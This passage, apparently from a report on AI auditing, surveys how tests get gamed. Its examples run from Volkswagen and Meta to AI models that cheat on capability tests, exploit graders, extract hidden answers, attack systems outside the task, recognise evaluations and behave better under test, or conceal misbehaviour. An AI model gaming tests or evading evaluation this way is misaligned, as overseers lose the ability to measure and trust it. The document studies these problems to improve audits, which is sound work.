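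The software could recognise the laboratory test, so repeating that test would not have exposed it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the discovery began in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions about the cars' emissions in normal use. In effect, they compared the official test with a source that Volkswagen didn't control, one of the safeguards that also work in the formal models.

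The EPA issued its first violation notice on 18 September 2015. A week later it announced that it would screen for such software in future checks. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of a car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if one front corner had struck a tree. Manufacturers knew that the barrier would always be on the driver's side. IIHS had chosen that side because many cars carry only a driver.

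Ratings improved quickly. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one performed at a good level, while three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side. The Nissan Rogue had 10 inches more intrusion, and one of its door-hinge pillars tore off.

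Some of the differences probably had nothing to do with the test. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side. In two of the seven SUVs, the difference was small enough to be normal variation between crashes. The Buick Encore's structure was equally strong on both sides, but it missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags.

Another comparison suggests that incentives also mattered. IIHS ran an older crash test, which involves 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Many manufacturers sell the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the older test on that side, so manufacturers had a reason to strengthen both sides against that kind of crash. They had no such reason for the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran. This explanation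 fits the results, but two cars are weak evidence.

IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that no midsize car in that year's results was rated poor or marginal for structure. *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* (Safe Home Alabama) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. Neither round retested the 2016 group, so the improvement can't be measured exactly.

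IIHS had also considered a cheaper remedy that would need only one crash per model. Kelsey Mays of Cars.com reported that the institute might choose the side at random, as it already did in roof-strength tests. If a manufacturer strengthened only one side of a model, the test would have a 50% chance of hitting the weak side. If it did this with ten models, the chance that every test would miss the weak side would be about one in a thousand.

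### Deception and design to the test

Volkswagen deceived its tester by making its cars run differently in the laboratory, so the result was false even as a measure of nitrogen oxides from those particular cars. The SUV manufacturers improved what IIHS measured and gave less attention to what it didn't. The RAV4 did not detect the test, and its driver-side structure was as strong in a real crash as in the laboratory. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix that side first if it helped them improve more models quickly.

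Whether designing to the test counts as gaming depends on how people interpret the score. Manufacturers earned a good rating if it means the driver is well protected, but the same rating overstates the car's safety if a family takes it to cover everyone in the front seats. So the argument that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score applies here too.

A developer that trains a chatbot to decline the kinds of harmful request on a public test is designing to the test. If it detects the auditor's account and sends the auditor's questions to a safer model, it is deceiving the auditor. Broader tests are a good remedy for designing to the test, as the passenger-side crash tests were. They do little to prevent deception if the developer can also recognise the new questions, so penalties must also be large enough that cheating is not worth the risk.

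### Scam advertisements in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of fraudulent advertisements on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, many of which used fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal company documents about Meta's response, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article. The case concerns an informal test of an advertising platform, not the rating of an AI model, but it is useful because the documents record what Meta knew about the test and why it acted.

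Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, where anyone can search advertisements by keyword. Staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching it, and one document called these searches a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams. There was no formal metric or pass mark, but Meta looked better when fewer scams appeared in the results.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent member of the ruling party, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing.

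Meta denies that any of this was misleading. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that when staff remove a scam from the library they also remove it from the platforms, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. The first point matters because people in Japan could no longer see the deleted advertisements. In that sense Meta's enforcement was real, whereas Volkswagen's software cleaned the exhaust only during a test.

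The second point holds only if the searches are a fair sample. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches find 400 of them. If staff delete those 400, the same searches find none, but the total falls by only 4%. The documents also described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". Meta's method was close to design to the test, but its stated aim of managing what regulators could find is closer to deception.

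Stone also cited a 50% fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. That figure is global and depends on how often people report scams, so it doesn't settle what happened in Japan. 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives police counts of social media investment scams, which rose from 352 in January 2025 to 1,326 in December, then fell to 483 in September 2026. These counts don't settle it either, because they cover every platform and only about 40% of the 2025 cases began with an advertisement. YouTube was the most common source of those cases.

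Meta later used the method elsewhere. Staff built keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". The company also changed the library so that every new search triggered another fraud check on the advertisements it returned. A regulator who repeated a search might therefore see an improvement that the first search had caused. To avoid this, a regulator could collect advertisements from ordinary users' feeds and compare them with the library.

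A real improvement in one country can overstate the improvement worldwide. Taiwan and Singapore made advertiser verification compulsory, and Meta's tests found that this immediately reduced scam advertisements there by up to 29%. But the company's systems then showed many of the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move to those countries too.

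Japan did not introduce the compulsory verification that Meta had feared, but its regulators have since asked for better evidence. The communications ministry adopted guidelines for monitoring the platforms in September 2025, before the Reuters article. In its July 2026 review, *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）総括* (総務省, 2026), the ministry found that Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given enough information about how many advertisements they removed. In August, seven government bodies asked five companies to strengthen their identity checks and respond quickly to removal requests. According to 日本時事新聞, the companies must report their results by March 2027, including the share of removal requests they acted on and how long they took. Such figures are harder to improve by cleaning up the results of a few searches, but regulators would have to trust the companies' own counts or find a way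 to check them.

The European Commission has instead relied on its own investigation. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements and reached a preliminary finding in December 2026 that Meta had broken EU law. Meta rejects the finding.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The fourth case does involve ratings of AI models, but they measured what users liked, not whether the models were safe. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, a user enters a question and votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The leaderboard turns the votes into a score for each model.

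Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from two million of these comparisons. They found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Companies with many models in the arena also received more of its data, including users' questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total.

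Publishing only the highest of several versions' scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points above the true value on average. Training on the arena's data can also help. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar questions. The gain may partly reflect a real improvement at answering arena users' questions, but it is poor evidence of improvement elsewhere.

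*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article, reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, although users didn't find it as good as some lower-ranked models. It adds that Meta may have entered a slightly different version, optimised for conversation, from the one it released to the public. If so, the public received a different model from the one that was rated, which is a more serious problem than a lucky score.

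LMArena disputed much of the study. In a reply quoted on Simon Willison's blog, it said it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. If that score used only votes cast after the company chose the model, luck in earlier testing would not inflate it, but the company would still have picked the version that suited arena voters best. Willison objected that the reply ignored the main concern, that companies could still discard dozens of weaker results without anyone knowing. The Decoder reports that LMArena said it tried to meet every company's testing requests within its capacity and was reviewing some of the study's recommendations.

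In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also rejected a claim that private testing could add 100 points, because the numbers behind it did not come from Chatbot Arena. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of the disagreement over that share is about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that can be downloaded but are not fully open-source. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

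Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and ran its own private tests for the study. They recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena knew about the private tests and allowed them, so the companies had not deceived it. But people who read the rankings without knowing how many attempts each score took might have been misled.

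### How common is gaming?

These four cases prove that gaming is possible, but they can't show how common it is, since they were chosen because something went wrong. They came to light through road measurements, an extra crash test, leaked documents and a large collection of voting data. Without such evidence, successful gaming will usually go unnoticed. People also seldom write reports about companies that knew a test and didn't exploit it.

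To estimate how often ratings are gamed, auditors would have to retest a random sample of audited systems in ways the companies couldn't anticipate. If none of 60 systems showed signs of gaming, and the new tests would have caught every case, the true rate would probably be below about 5%.

There is little evidence that companies deliberately game AI fairness ratings. None of these four cases involves such a rating. Simulations show only what a company could hide, and the New York hiring audit that used random scores does not establish whether anyone meant to mislead. None of this is a documented case of deliberate gaming, but companies could be doing it undetected, since outsiders can rarely check a hiring tool in normal use as the researchers in West Virginia checked Volkswagen's cars.

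## Experiments on AI models that know or recognise the test

An AI model can get a misleading audit score even when nobody at the company tries to game the audit. Its training data may include the test questions, it may find a shortcut that the auditor overlooked, or it may recognise the test and behave differently. Models are easier to experiment on than companies because researchers can run the same task thousands of times, changing only one detail.

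### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | What to compare | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model on published test items | Published items and new items of the same kind | The score changes on the new items, and the training data contains the old ones |
| The model exploits a flaw in the test | The same task before and after the auditor fixes the flaw | The score falls, and the record of the model's actions shows the shortcut |
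| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | The same task with and without signs that it is a test | The model's behaviour changes with the signs |

These comparisons can mislead because new items may happen to be harder, and removing the signs of a test may also change the task. The causes can also occur together. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the test's answers. The model's score might well have dropped on new questions even if Anthropic had never trained it on the old ones.

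### One published prompt and 200 variants

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that some models do too badly on a published test, whereas auditors usually worry that a model will do too well. The experiment used a prompt that other researchers published in November 2023. The prompt pressures a model to trade on inside information, and the correct response is to refuse.

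Aithos, a research foundation, wrote 200 variants of the original prompt with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, fifty were much longer, and the other hundred were about the same length. Aithos ran each prompt 100 times on eight models and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model went ahead with the insider trading. The table shows three of the newer models.

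| Model | Much shorter variants | Published prompt | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | about 1% | over 85% | high, but varied widely |

An audit that used only the published prompt would therefore have made Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 look much less safe than one that used a short version of the same request. If their developers had trained them to refuse the published prompt, the models should have looked safer with it than with the short version.

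Aithos suggests that seeing the prompt in training gave these two models a blind spot, but the evidence for that is weak. Claude Haiku 3 also failed most often on the published prompt and variants of similar length, although its training data ended before the prompt came out. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the original, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter. The researchers who published the prompt included a marker string so that developers could keep it out of training data, but nobody has shown whether developers did so.

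Models may simply be very sensitive to wording. In an earlier experiment at Aithos, superficial changes to an insider-trading scenario raised three models' violation rates from zero to 70–88% (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*). *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a shorter account of the 200-variant experiment, does not determine the cause. To identify it, researchers could train two copies of a model and include the prompt in the training data of only one.

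Using a test's published wording can also make models look safer than they are. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that rewording well-known safety prompts sharply raised the rate of harmful responses. An auditor therefore can't correct for a test's wording being public by applying a fixed adjustment to the score.

### Older evidence on reused tests

Researchers have worried for years that repeated use would make a test's results less valid, but the older evidence is fairly reassuring. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, an image recognition test that researchers had used for almost a decade. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to adaptation to the old test. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues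 examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The rankings on the two sets were usually similar.

This evidence may not extend to safety audits. A stable ranking is enough to choose the best image classifier, but a fixed pass mark also needs stable scores, and scores on the new ImageNet were much lower. Kaggle entrants also saw only their scores on the first set, not its answers, whereas a language model's training data can contain a whole safety test along with discussions of how to respond. Unlike an image classifier, a language model may also look for loopholes or act differently because a prompt seems to come from a test.

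NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now runs some tests on data that developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start by testing models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Withholding the data keeps developers from training models on the test items, but it doesn't remove flaws in the scoring or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

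### Cheating on capability tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task.

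Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). These rates are minimums because the AI monitor used to detect cheating can miss cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

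In one test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing a capability result. They know of no successful cheating in their published figures, but they can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Asking the models is little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning a model writes as it works isn't enough either, because the models often didn't mention the cheating there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

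METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that the result could depend entirely on how it treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
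|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but that may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

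### NIST's advice to testers

Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works in practice. According to NIST's *Background*, the evaluator's intent matters, not the model's. Exploiting a loophole makes the score invalid even if the model breaks no stated rule, and it penalises models that solve the task as the evaluator intended.

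CAISI searched its records of past tests for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that reveals the answer. GPT-5, for example, found online walkthroughs for hacking challenges. Unlike training on test items, this can happen even when the items are newer than the model. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular software flaw, but flooded it with random data instead.

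Successful cheating was rare in most of the tests. It occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, grader gaming occurred in 0.2% of runs, but all five cases came from o4-mini, whose own rate was 1%.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI tools to search evaluation records for suspicious runs, which people then check. The tools worked better when given the intended solution for comparison. CAISI also advises testers to close loopholes and state the rules precisely. For CVE-Bench, it added instructions that models must use the specified flaw and that crashing the server another way counts as failure.

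Some repairs make a test less realistic. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, although programmers normally have internet access at work. In its cybersecurity tests, models can install software and visit approved sites. While investigating, CAISI also learned from other testers' published records that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either. Two testers could therefore have reported the same metric for the same model under different conditions.

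### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to fix than a loophole. Researchers can measure it by asking a model whether a conversation is a test, looking for unprompted remarks about testing, or examining the model's internal activity, but these methods give very different figures.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic included in the model's system card. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

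Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses the model's internal activity to assess evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge looked for evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. It found such evidence in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

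That omission could matter a lot. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and awareness of the test influenced 430 others in which the model behaved well. The true rate is 2% if the model would have behaved just as well without noticing the test, and 45% if it would have misbehaved in all 430. The audit alone can't show where in that range the true rate falls.

### A safer model, or one that noticed?

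*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards) worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

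On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Fable looked much more honest. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often outside the obvious traps. If that is right, much of Fable's apparent improvement came from recognising the traps. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

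Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. The tests checked how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

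Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them that it was a test made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose changed it in the opposite direction. A model told that a test measures persistence, for example, might continue past a warning that would otherwise stop it. The effect of stating a purpose may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, not only that it was a benchmark.

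An auditor therefore needs to know what a model takes the test to be about, and the model's stated reasoning may not reveal it. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide them. On that view, a test result, good or bad, can't settle whether a model is safe, so auditors need evidence from outside the test.

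### Replaying real conversations

One way to get such evidence is to make the test out of real use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
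2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader counts each known kind, and its rate becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with the outcome.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

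Replayed conversations look much less like tests than conventional tests do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, but in less than 0.02% of real or replayed conversations.

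### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
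| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction. However, the method would have detected this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

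Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7. Over all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

The replay did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for 8. That comparison favours the replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when a rate changes a lot. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

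The timing also limits what the result proves, because the forecasts in the table came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI registered its first forecasts before the release, but improved the method and replaced them afterwards. The team had not yet looked at the outcomes when it replaced them, so it could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Even then, a single rate might not stay accurate for long, because many rates varied more during one model's period of use than between successive models.

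### What a replay misses

According to OpenAI, a replay can't measure harms that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests, which look for such failures directly.

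Old conversations also can't represent uses that don't exist yet. A new tool or a more capable model may attract different requests. The main study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies had built on the models, so its forecasts don't cover those settings. It also regenerated only one reply per conversation, although generating several didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

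Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, the code and examples of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

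A good forecast doesn't prove that the grader is right. The same grader checks the replies before and after release, so if it misses a kind of deception both times, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be too low. For some misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be less informative in later models.

Outside auditors rarely have access to recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation that already runs a chatbot, such as the Portuguese-language pharmacy service in the earlier example, could do better by replaying its own customers' conversations,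 provided it has their permission and enough conversations to detect the harms it cares about.

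## Choosing, updating and retiring metrics in an audit catalogue

An organisation that tests a chatbot on its own customers' conversations gets a result that suits its setting, but a regulator can't easily compare that result with other organisations' results. The editors of an audit catalogue have to weigh these two concerns. They can require one fixed list of metrics in every audit, let auditors choose metrics for each setting, or combine a common core of metrics with extra ones for each setting. They also have to decide when to change an entry and how to compare results from before and after the change.

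### The case for one fixed list

A fixed list of metrics is easy to use because an auditor can write the software once, a company can collect the same data every year, and a buyer can compare two products. It also stops a company from calculating many fairness metrics and publishing only a flattering one, which Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call inter-metric fairness hacking in *Fairness Hacking*. If an unfair tool has a 20% chance of passing any one metric, a company that tries five unrelated metrics has a 67% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but it still grows with every metric the company tries.

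People can also disagree about metrics in good faith. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White ones to have been scored medium or high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when reoffending rates differ between groups, and Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of hacking. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) take the dispute as a lesson in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that audits of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions unless someone specifies the criteria.

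A company can still choose a flattering sample when the metric is fixed. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) use the term "discrimination hacking" for selecting a model because it looks fair on particular data, whether deliberately or by accident. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten random divisions into training and test data, and measured the demographic parity gap between men and women each time. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of any other type. But in one of the ten divisions its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company could publish only that division's results and present logistic regression as the fairest type.

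The auditor's choices can also change the result, even when the model and metric stay the same. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, predicted who had public health insurance from US census data, and found that changing only how they evaluated a model could give it a very different equalised odds gap. They recommend computing the metric under every plausible combination of choices and looking at the spread. An audit with five choices and three options for each would produce 243 results, which a computer can usually calculate quickly. Black and colleagues recommend that companies register their fairness tests in advance, and that regulators test models on hidden populations and update those populations regularly. A fixed list of metrics therefore needs to specify the data and the procedure as well as the formula.

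Even a fully specified formula can mean different things in different uses. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines 18 metrics for judging whether data are good enough for AI. One has nearly the same formula as the impact ratio. ETSI applied it to US census data from 1994, in which 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men earned more than $50,000, and got a ratio of 0.36. In a hiring audit, 0.36 would suggest that a tool strongly favours men. But no tool selected anyone here, and a perfectly accurate dataset would show the same ratio if men's and women's incomes really differed this much. The figure is a useful warning to anyone who trains a model on these data, but the impact ratio's 0.8 pass mark has no obvious meaning for it.

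ETSI concludes that its metrics do not apply universally. Timeliness matters for engine sensors but not for an old census, and checking the accuracy of people's stated incomes requires something like tax records. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the working group also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against all 18 metrics. Such a tool makes a fixed list even easier to apply, including any metrics that don't suit the dataset.

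### Starting from the setting

An auditor can instead begin with the setting and choose metrics last. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to do this. Their example is a rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank applicants for a safety-critical job, the Rail Operations Controller, in 20 regions. HR staff could also question a chatbot about the applicants. The evaluators work in four steps:

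1. They interview staff and managers and read policies to learn who the tool affects and how hiring works now.
2. They turn people's concerns into named constructs. A manager's worry that the tool creates extra work becomes "productivity", and the question of who benefits and who takes on new risks becomes "fairness and equity".
3. They describe how the tool could affect each construct. For example, hurried reviewers might consider only the applicants at the top of the ranking.
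4. They list the evidence they need, and separate what they can learn from the model's outputs from what they have to observe at work.

The result is a "context brief", which the evaluators use to choose metrics. For the rail operator, an impact ratio would cover part of the fairness concern, but it wouldn't show whether reviewers ignore everyone below the top ten. An auditor could test that by giving reviewers the same applicants in a different order.

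Holmes and colleagues use the rail operator only as an illustration, so the example can't show whether audits designed this way find more problems. The method also takes time and expertise, and gives the company more opportunity to influence the choice of metrics. If the evaluators interview only managers and HR staff, the brief may leave out what matters to applicants.

Auditors can save time by using records that a company already has to keep, such as accident reports. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that records collected for compliance often can't support comparisons between systems. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states the claim first and then checks five things:

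- whether the recorded event represents the property in the claim
- how many opportunities there were for the event to happen
- the conditions in which the system operated
- how people detected, classified and reported the events
- who controls the data and chooses the comparison.

Driverless cars show why all five matter. If one company reports 10 crashes in a million miles and another reports 20 in four million, the first has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate. Even the rates aren't comparable if the first company drives in city centres and the second on quiet suburban roads, or if only one of them has sensors that detect minor bumps. Lin and colleagues add that California has changed its reporting rules for these cars, so a difference between years may reflect the new rules rather than safer driving.

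New York's published bias audits would fail several of these checks if someone used them to rank hiring tools, because they cover different jobs and have different amounts of missing data. The contract is a conceptual proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tested on a set of audits. It would still take little effort to adopt, since it mostly requires writing down assumptions that the comparison already depends on.

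### What testers learned in Singapore

Singapore has tried fitting tests to real products. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched in February 2025. Each product had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or intended for use. IMDA paired 16 outside specialist testers with 17 organisations that had deployed such products. The testers assessed the whole application, because the data and systems around a model can also fail.

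According to TechNode Global, it was hard to narrow risks and tests down to a specific situation, and the organisers recommend involving subject experts throughout an application's life. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A catalogue can't replace these experts, so its editors should include the experts' time when comparing the cost of a tailored audit with that of a fixed list.

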